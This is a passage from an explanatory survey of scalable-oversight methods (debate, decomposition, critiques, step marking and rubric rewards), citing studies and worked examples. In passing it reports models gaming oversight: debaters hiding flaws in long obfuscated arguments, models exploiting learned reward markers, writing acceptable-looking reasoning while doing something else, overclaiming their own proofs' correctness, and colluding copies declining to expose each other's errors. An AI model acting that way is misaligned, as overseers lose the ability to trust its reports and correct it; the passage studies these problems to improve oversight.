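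Suppose Alice falsely claims that there are 173 primes. She must divide her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims 97 primes in the first half and 76 in the second. Bob knows that the second half has only 75, so he picks it. Alice then claims 38 primes in each half of that range. The upper half has only 37, so Bob picks that. After ten such choices, a single number remains, perhaps 1,001, and Alice has to call it prime. The judge divides it by 7 and gets 143, so Alice loses. The judge has checked only ten additions and one number. At depth 20, the debate would take 20 steps, while full decomposition would involve more than a million numbers.

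If Alice had said 172, she could have split every range truthfully, and Bob would have ended up disputing a true statement. One path can therefore be evidence about the whole tree, because Bob could have chosen any path and none would have let him win against a true answer. But this depends on Bob choosing a path that leads to an error. If he had picked the first half, where Alice's count of 97 was right, she would have won with a false total.

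A debate in ordinary language can also narrow a large dispute to a question that a person can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a code library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company runs a different version. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

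Debate is mainly a way to train models. Two models improve by debating each other, with a reward for the one the judge picks as the winner. The trained model can then answer questions without a debate.

### What the theorem says

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with a theorem that a limited judge could supervise every problem in a class called PSPACE, given enough rounds of debate. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. They include perfect play in board games with a limited number of turns. The judge's work also grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Leike and colleagues later applied the same reasoning to recursive reward modelling, where each extra level of help widens the range of problems that the user can handle.

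The theorem assumes that the judge applies the rules correctly and never errs on the final claim. It also assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. Bob needed computing power to know how many primes were in each range. Counting them is easy with 1,024 numbers, but the theorem assumes he can also do it for ranges too large for any real computer.

Irving and colleagues described the result as an analogy. The practical case for debate depends on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues also gave reasons to doubt human judges, who tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Judges may also find it unnatural that refuting one claim is enough to win, and keep believing the refuted debater because another of that debater's points was more moving. Arguments that add up many pieces of weak evidence are even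 harder to judge, so Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each piece, which would let opponents attack overconfidence. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) adds that the 2018 paper mentions the competitive game between the debaters but does not formally analyse it.

Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest player and a liar both saw the whole image. Each named a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six. The judge sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time. When the judge saw only four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

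The liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. This rule mattered a good deal, because it left the honest player only one claim to disprove. Without it, accuracy with six pixels was 74.4%. But neither player could lie about a pixel, so the experiment tested how well opponents choose evidence and was a weak test of how well they argue.

### A flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people, many of them about physics questions. Barnes and Christiano fixed several weaknesses along the way. One was that a debater could make claims that were each true but misleading together. To fix this, they let debaters also dispute, in each round, whether the claims taken together support the answer. This makes the step from the claims to the answer a subtask that an opponent can attack.

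Another fix prevented debaters from changing what they meant. The opponent could question a saved copy of a debater about an earlier statement, and the copy did not know which part of the argument was now in dispute. A vague statement then led to inconsistent answers, which the opponent could show to the judge.

They found no fix for obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows from a separate, reliable method that the conclusion is false, so they can truthfully say that the argument contains a mistake, but not which step is wrong. A step chosen at random has a 0.1% chance of being the flawed one. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help either, because the debater would have to guess which half contains the flaw about ten times in a row, with a 50% chance of being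 right each time.

A dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, a vague complaint, and a correct sampled step. If she starts with even odds that the argument is sound, checking one step raises the probability from 50% to 50.03%. After 500 correct steps it is 67%, and she has to check 948 to reach 95%. She could side with whoever complains, but then every long argument would lose, including the honest ones, and if she instead ignored complaints that don't name a step, obfuscated arguments would win.

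Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but nobody can find them. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors below some value X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Honest arguments were also long. Two examples had about 30 claims each and were less than half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side.

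In their recipe for building such an argument, the debater picks a substantial claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. The debater ends up either defending something true or accumulating false claims that can be treated as established, and with enough of those false claims, almost any answer is easy to defend.

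### Why decomposition has the same problem

A flaw can still be hidden among 1,000 steps when decomposition is used without an opposing debater. A person who checks every step will find the flaw if she can recognise it, but scalable oversight is meant for work where that many checks are impractical.

Under iterated amplification, a model answers most of the subquestions. If the model can't tell which step is wrong, it may reasonably approve every step, since each has a 99.9% chance of being right. The person combining those approvals then accepts a false conclusion, and nobody can distinguish the tree of subquestions from a sound one without expanding all of it.

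Learned decomposition could make this worse, because a decomposer rewarded when overseers approve its parts can benefit from a hidden flaw without knowing where it is. An honest decomposer may also fail to help, because a model's reasons for an answer, like those of the clinic's ultrasound technician, may not divide into steps that people understand. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts are justified in being 90% confident much more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson could check.

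Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with either decomposition or debate, people could trust only two kinds of argument: those short enough for a random search to find their flaws, and those robust enough to remain correct unless they contain many flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* says that debate still needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that models explore enough during training.

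### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits what Alice may leave out of her argument. In the simplest version, she has to write out all of it in steps that a person could check. Bob reads every step and names one that he thinks is wrong, and a person judges only that step. For the argument of 1,000 steps, Bob makes 1,000 checks and the person makes one. Bob can find the flaw because it is in a step small enough for him to recognise it.

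Debate is "doubly efficient" when it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with only somewhat more computation than the full argument requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. In their example, a lawyer could give feedback on a whole contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions, by judging a small, fixed number of sentences.

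The model has to be able to write a complete argument that a person could check. This rules out the technician's judgement unless someone can turn it into explicit steps. Alice also can no longer leave most of the tree unwritten, which loses part of the reduction in work that made the original debate attractive.

A second version allows for judges who disagree. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice excludes a study because of its methods. She has to state how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If Bob objects, a group of raters judges the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them agree that it is flawed.

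Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore uses a number, K, to measure how strongly changes in individual judgements can affect the final result. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K but not with the length of the argument. That number can still be enormous, and with K = 1 the protocol's formula calls for about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step. Proofs often use constants far larger than practice would need, so this figure doesn't make the idea useless.

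Both versions assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when people are systematically wrong about some kinds of steps, and whether debate can handle arguments too long to write out.

### A debater who only has to estimate

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 method, returns to splitting claims during the debate but changes who has to find the mistake. In ordinary debate, Bob has to locate the flaw in Alice's argument. In the 2025 method, he only has to estimate how likely each of her claims is to be true, and Alice has to find an estimate that is wrong. If neither can locate the flaw, Bob wins.

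The protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw using Bob's probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
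4. A random draw from those probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the current claim then holds. The result counts as 1 or 0. If Alice called Bob's earlier probability too low, her reward is the result minus that probability. If she called it too high, the sign is reversed, and if she called it about right, she gets nothing. Bob loses whatever she gains.
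5. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. In the last round, a human verdict replaces the random draw, so Bob's final probability has to match human judgement.

The rewards grow by a fixed factor each round. If Bob lies early on and then switches to honest estimates, his probabilities become inconsistent. An honest Alice can collect a reward for pointing out the inconsistency, and because the rewards grow, it is larger than anything she lost before.

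In the argument of 1,000 steps with one hidden flaw, Bob escapes obfuscation by estimating how likely each part is to be sound. Alice splits the argument into ten groups of 100 steps. Bob knows that exactly one group contains the flaw but not which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being sound. Alice picks a group and splits it into ten groups of ten steps, and Bob gives each of these a 99% chance. She then splits one of these into single steps, and Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance. A person judges the step that Alice picks.

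If Alice calls that last estimate too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one, so on average she gains nothing. Calling it too high is no better. Bob also gave her conclusion no chance of being true at the start, so she misses the initial reward. He has told the judge that the argument is wrong without saying where, and Alice can't gain by challenging his estimates.

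### Stable arguments

Bob could try the same trick on an honest Alice. If all 1,000 steps are correct, he can still claim that exactly one is wrong and give each step a 99.9% chance of being correct. When the person confirms the last step, Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so Alice earns very little for being right, even though Bob was completely wrong about the conclusion.

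The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that small errors can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. An argument is robust when ρ is small.

Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies support it. Overturning two of the eight would remove the majority. If two of the eight were wrong, chosen at random, each study would have a 25% chance of being wrong, but the majority would be certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. With 800 positive studies out of 1,200, ρ would still be about 4. For a chain in which every step has to hold, ρ equals the number of steps, because a single error breaks the chain.

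The size of ρ determines how many debates training needs. With three levels of ten subclaims each, an opponent who checks at random needs on the order of 10³, or 1,000, debates to catch one flaw. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ³ debates before its rewards carry a useful signal. That is 64 if ρ is 4, but if ρ is 10 it is 1,000, the same as checking at random.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two main results. First, if Alice knows a stable way to split the question and can answer every subclaim, she can earn a guaranteed average reward by telling the truth, whatever Bob does. Second, whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, some Bob with a bounded amount of extra computation can cap her average reward at a level roughly proportional to how often her answers are right. The second result holds even for unstable arguments. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting arguments,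 including some correct ones that depend on many exact steps, such as mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write proofs in a language that a computer can check and keep debate for claims that depend on noisy evidence.

The original preprint defined stability in a way that broke the main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition, which now limits errors in each subclaim's own probability, as above, rather than in its probability given the other subclaims.

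The guarantees concern averages over many questions, so a judge can still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate. The theory also assumes that human judgement in the last round is correct. Bob's extra computation may be large, because the bound on it contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten.

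The proof also shows only that a good Bob exists. It constructs him through a series of corrections that each require the true answers, so nobody could use that procedure on an unsolved problem. Ordinary training would have to find a similar Bob some other way, and the paper reports no experiments on whether it can.

### Experiments up to 2024

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the correct answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Others, who had not read the whole text, then chose between the two answers. The arguments did not make them more accurate, but short extracts from the text, chosen by people, did. A follow-up the same year let the writers respond to each other's arguments, and this made no difference either.

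Later experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which one consultant argues for a single answer and the judge can question them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people argue about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the consultancy errors to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

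Akbir Khan and colleagues obtained the strongest early result for debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Language models that could read a story argued for two different answers to a question about it, to judges who couldn't read the story. The debaters could quote from the text, and judges could see which quotations were genuine.

| Judge | Without help | After a debate |
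|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 88% |

The genuine quotations probably explain part of the difference from Parrish and colleagues' result, because extracts helped their readers too. The judges in both studies lacked information, and a quotation supplies some of it directly. An overseer who can read every row of a budget but doesn't understand the accounting has the information but lacks the expertise to judge it.

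Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested that difference in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using language models as both debaters and judges. Their tasks included reading comprehension, mathematics, programming and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when the judge lacked access to a text, but results for that comparison were mixed on the other tasks.

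Such comparisons also favour debate by making the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. In those cases the judge hears only a skilled liar, whereas a judge in a debate always hears someone defend the truth. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a stronger model proposes an answer, a critic may support or attack it, and a weaker judge then scores it. Neither the model nor the critic has to argue for a falsehood, which is closer to how a laboratory would use debate to train a model.

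### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies suggest that the judge's ability matters as much as the debaters'. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises a 2025 study of scaling laws for oversight that compared debate with three other games between a weaker overseer and a stronger model. At a given gap in strength, debate had the highest success rate, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen model became stronger.

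*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) tested models on code and logic. Debate improved on the baselines when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Judges above that level included Claude Opus 4.5, judging Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash, judging Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those judges are weaker than the debaters, but the first pair is only one model version apart.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares each judge's verdict with what the judge believed beforehand, so that debate isn't credited for answers the judge already knew. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068), and the rise only just met the usual standard of significance (p = 0.044). Still, the two models began at almost the same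 accuracy, so the ability to answer a question doesn't seem to guarantee the ability to judge a debate about it.

Weak judges might do better if the models cooperate instead of arguing against each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step to try to reach a consensus, which the judge then checks. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger groups of judges. The proposed explanation is that weak judges can follow an agreed chain of small steps more easily than they can settle a dispute between skilled opponents. However, the consensus could be wrong if both models make the same mistake, and the breakdown by judge covers only this pair of models.

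*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, a research note by Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to a direct comparison of debate with decomposition. It found little or no benefit from debate over a lone judge. Splitting the check produced a gain, but the gain was within noise.

These experiments don't show which method handles obfuscated arguments better. A fair test would give both methods the same long arguments, judge and amount of human time, and would include some arguments whose flaws the models can't find.

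### Choosing between them

Debate suits work in which one serious flaw is enough to reject an answer, and another model is able to find that flaw and is rewarded for exposing it. Two copies of one model may overlook the same error or learn not to expose each other's errors, and the judge then hears no objection to a bad answer. An able opponent would tell the clinic manager that the payroll contradicts the opening hours, and she could check this in the two documents. She wouldn't need a decomposer that came up with the comparison. An opponent could also point out that the insurance is missing.

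Decomposition suits work whose parts the overseer can judge without an opposing model's help. The manager can compare the rent with the lease and the wages with her staff's contracts, even if no second model is available or she trusts neither model. She also learns which rows are right, which matters if she wants to correct the budget and not just reject it. A debate may end after exposing only one of several errors.

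She could use both decomposition and debate, checking the rows she understands and asking an opponent to look for contradictions between them. If the opponent found none, she would still need evidence that it could have found one, such as its record on old budgets with planted errors.

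## How does decomposition relate to critiques, step-by-step marking and rubrics?

Critique-based oversight uses criticism as debate does, but without a contest. A model reads an answer and lists possible flaws, and the overseer checks each one. If the model reports that the rent in the clinic's budget is lower than the rent in the lease, the clinic manager can check in a minute by opening the lease.

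But that critique covers only one row. The critic may have read the other 299 and found them sound, or it may have missed something. Decomposition can give her a list of parts that covers the whole budget, so she knows what she has checked, but she has to find the flaw in each part herself. A critic can also point out omissions, as an opponent in a debate can.

### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested critiques of short summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries by imitating human-written critiques. Labellers then looked for flaws in new summaries, alone or with up to eight model-written critiques that they could use, edit or ignore.

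Labellers who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than labellers who didn't. For model-written summaries, they found at least one flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% without critiques, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. Most of the critiques pointed out something that the summary had left out.

To test whether labellers were simply accepting bad critiques they were given, the researchers also had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Labellers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it, so even with help they missed more than half of the flaws, on a task that took them ten minutes at most. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unassisted labellers, so the help did not make labellers much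 more credulous.

### Flaws left unsaid

Critiques can help only with flaws that the critic puts into words, and a model may recognise that something is wrong without being able to explain it. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. In the first, the model picked the answer it considered less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, a person judged how serious the critiques were, and the answer with the less serious critique was chosen.

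For summaries, the model's own pick was better than the choice based on critiques, and larger models did not close the gap. Saunders and colleagues concluded that models have relevant knowledge that they do not express as critiques. They also mention a less interesting possibility, that a model recognises a labeller's writing style and predicts that this labeller's answers tend to be flawed. The gap also appeared on a logic puzzle, but critiques did better than the model's own pick on addition and reading comprehension.

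These were 2022 models. Newer reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which makes some unstated flaws visible. *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven such models on requests for recommendations with faulty premises. When a model's reasoning identified the faulty premise, its final answer did not mention it 27% of the time. Nobody had asked these models for a critique, and asking for one might have revealed more of the problems.

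Models can also be poor critics of their own work. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about audio recordings, only two models judged their own reasoning more accurately than other models' reasoning. Some of the strongest critics overall were noticeably worse at judging their own reasoning.

### Real bugs and invented ones

A critic that raises more objections will catch more real flaws, but it will also invent more flaws that aren't there. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied this trade-off with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and CriticGPT learned from the rankings through RLHF.

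CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, even though the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Contractors preferred the model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally.

To control the number of objections, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each program and kept the one with the highest value of

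reward model's score + m × number of highlighted problems

A larger m favours longer critiques, which are more thorough but contain more invented bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training. When people deleted some of the critic's comments, the edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs and were about as thorough as the originals.

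CriticGPT also looked for problems in ChatGPT training answers, most of them not programs, that a labeller had called "flawless". Contractors reviewed only the answers it flagged, and in 24% of these they agreed that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second labeller gave answers rated "flawless" a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% excludes answers it did not flag.

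The programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs that spread across many lines. A critic that attaches each comment to a quoted passage may struggle with such bugs, since each passage can look fine on its own. They also assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, but did not test this by training a new model on the assisted judgements.

### Critics at work

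OpenAI has since built a more capable code reviewer into Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that by October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 proposed code changes from outside the company each day. Developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so the team accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for more reliable comments. They value a comment as

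P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment that is right half the time saves 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes on average. A comment that is right 20% of the time saves 12 − 5 − 8 = −1 minute, so the critic should leave it out. If catching the bug would save 100 hours, even a comment with a 1% chance of being right is worth checking. An overseer looking for dangerous behaviour would therefore want a much less selective critic than a programmer would.

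A critic used in training should also be less selective about what it flags than one used by developers, because nobody has to read its false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using the same reviewer for both purposes risks failure in both.

When the reviewer commented on code inside OpenAI, the author changed the code 52.7% of the time, compared with 46% for changes that Codex wrote entirely. The writer and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so the team watches for signs that the model has learned to get around its own checks. The team considers the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code but acknowledges having no clean way to measure this. An author may also change code in response to a wrong comment.

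Critiques of AI agents still contain many mistakes. In *Counsel* (2026), human reviewers rated between 43% and 63% of such critiques "Spot On", depending on the critic and the task.

We also can't assume that people will reject bad critiques. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied raters who checked facts with a model's help. Raters who saw the model's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the cases the model got wrong. Showing them two contrasting verdicts seemed to reduce the problem.

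Judges who share one critique may also be less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a case in which four people rated a research paper using the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is weak evidence, but the closer agreement could mean that all four relied on the same selection of evidence.

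### Judging critiques of critiques

If a critique is too hard for the overseer to check, another critic can criticise it. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) suggest that each further level of critique is easier to judge than the one below. (This is a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied program repair.) Leike and colleagues' recursive reward modelling also uses assistants to help judge other assistants.

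In the first experiment, 32 people worked on multiple-choice tests. Some answered the questions directly. Others read two of those answers, wrote a critique comparing them and gave their own answer. At the next level, people read two answers and two critiques before answering. The last column below shows the best result from a majority vote among lower-level answers or critiques, with about the same total effort.

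| Test | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote, same effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose with each level of critique on all five tests, and people usually needed less time. But people at the higher levels had more of other people's work to read. Compared with a vote that took similar effort, critiques of critiques were clearly more accurate only in mathematics, and on the other tests they led by at most one question out of 64. A third level did somewhat better on the two tests where it was tried, beating the best vote by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics.

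The second experiment is closer to oversight. The questions were harder, and two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, outscored the human participants on them. The models wrote the answers and all the earlier critiques, and people gave only the final judgement.

| Test and model | People alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
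| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People did much better when they could see the models' work, and those who judged answers scored 1.6 to 7 points higher than the models that wrote them. The extra levels helped much less. Accuracy fell at the last level in three of the four rows, and with only 64 questions, most of the differences between levels could easily be due to chance. The experiment supports showing people a critique, but provides little evidence for having them judge critiques of critiques of critiques.

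Models gained even less when they did all the judging themselves. Qwen2.5 14B found the right answer 55.5% of the time when one of the two answers it received was right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. Further levels of critique can do little to fix a mistake that every earlier attempt shares. These are small models by 2026 standards. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that judge other judges, still describes the field as promising but new.

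Wen, Lou and colleagues consider their method closer to debate than to decomposition, because it follows one dispute in more depth instead of covering every part of a task. Unlike in debate, neither side has to win, so a judge may reject both critiques.

### Marking every step

Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, whereas outcome supervision marks only the final answer. According to *AutoPRM* (2024), people usually mark the steps by finding the first one that is wrong, or that makes the right answer unreachable unless someone revises it. They mark every earlier step as correct, and mark that first bad step and all later ones as incorrect. A process reward model then learns to predict these marks.

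*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) scores a whole solution by multiplying the model's estimates of how likely each step is to be correct. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 30%, the score falls to 0.25, so the good steps don't mask the bad one. But 100 steps at 98% each score only 0.13, so multiplying favours short solutions. Mai and colleagues' sum had the opposite problem, because it rewarded a planner for adding trivial parts.

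*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that feedback on the final answer was an efficient way to get more answers right, but that feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, mattered when the reasoning also had to be right. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), Lightman and colleagues were the first to show, in 2023, that using a model to check steps independently improves mathematical reasoning.

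Step marking looked like a natural way to train reasoning models, but later work found several problems:

- Models learn to exploit the marker. *VeriGate* (2026) credits process reward models with showing more precisely which steps deserve reward, but says that a model trained directly on their scores can exploit systematic errors in them without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same complaint. A program that compares the final answer with a key is much harder to fool, and a learned marker brings the weakness back.
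- The markers generalise poorly. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that most did badly on mathematics harder than the two standard problem sets, and worse than ordinary language models that someone had simply asked to criticise each step.
- Many steps have no clear mark. Whether an agent was right to open a particular file may depend on what happens an hour later, so developers have to estimate the value of the step from the eventual result.

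Researchers have extended step-by-step marking to science and medicine, and *BioPRM* (2026) applies it to laboratory procedures in biology. But *PRO-Step* finds that most of the research concerns formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct.

Rewarding reasoning for looking acceptable could also weaken oversight. A model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while doing something else, and people who read the reasoning to catch bad behaviour will then learn less from it. OpenAI investigated this after it accidentally graded some models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, and concluded that the training was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

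Step-by-step marking resembles decomposition, since a judge looks at small pieces instead of the whole. But the model writes those pieces to reach an answer, so a single step can contain a page of algebra that the overseer can't follow. The labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025) partly address this. They count a step as good only if someone can verify it from common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference, and they count a correct step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort. A model trained on such marks would be rewarded for writing steps that people can check. But Wen and colleagues' work with programmers showed that people can be poor judges of which pieces will help them, so the rule would need a test with real overseers.

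### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric splits the evaluation into separate criteria but leaves the answer whole. For the clinic's budget, a rubric might give five points for covering every signed contract, four for having enough cash to pay wages in March, and three for keeping a reserve. A budget that meets only the first two criteria would score nine points out of 12, or 0.75.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use weighted criteria like these, written for each prompt, as the reward in reinforcement learning. Checking a mathematical answer against a key is then a rubric with one criterion. Developers can also train on questions that have no single right answer, as long as a judge can assess each criterion. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining answer checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones did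 better than using either alone.

With a rubric, as with any other way of splitting up the evaluation, the model loses no points for a flaw that no criterion covers. Adding up points can also hide a serious failure. A budget that leaves too little money for wages in March still scores 0.67 on the rubric above.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows in detail what can go wrong when a rubric score becomes a reward. The rubric gives a mathematical proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs, and a verifier model learned to list each proof's problems and predict its score. The verifier's scores then served as the reward for training another model to write proofs.

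The first weakness was that the verifier was rewarded for predicting the right score, so it could correctly give a bad proof 0 while making up the reason. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the verifier's critiques, trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade for critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's score predictions remained as accurate as before. However, those averages came from the meta-verifier, whose grades the verifier had been trained to raise.

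The proof writer had a different weakness. When asked to mark its own proof, it tended to declare it correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the writer's assessment of it. For a proof that deserves 0, the writer earns 0.24 if it marks the proof 0 and gives the real reasons, but nothing if it claims full marks. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the writer earns more by fixing a flaw than by reporting it.

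The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. Mathematicians marked the proofs for both. For the hardest problems, the model began with 64 proofs, criticised each one 64 times and revised them for up to 16 rounds. The results therefore measure the whole system, including this search, and do not show how much the rubric reward contributed.

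In the last two rounds of training, models also replaced the mathematicians who had labelled new proofs. The verifier criticised each proof several times, and the meta-verifier voted on whether the claimed problems were real. A proof got full marks if the vote confirmed none of these problems. Checks showed that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. That is encouraging for proofs, on which mathematicians mostly agree, but a model trained to apply a rubric for whether the clinic should expand would have no such consensus to learn from.

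### A critic for each part

In that labelling procedure, one model finds problems and another judges them. A person can judge them instead. Splitting the answer into parts first ensures that the critic checks all of it.

Suppose a decomposer splits the clinic's budget into ten parts, such as premises, payroll and equipment. It adds an eleventh subtask that compares income with payroll and a twelfth that asks what the budget has left out. A critic examines each of the twelve with the relevant documents and either names a problem or reports none. It names five:

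- **Premises:** The rent is £500 a month lower than in the lease. The manager opens the lease and upholds the critique, which adds £6,000 to the year's costs.
- **Payroll:** The receptionist's pay rise is missing. The manager knows that the rise starts a year later, so she rejects the critique.
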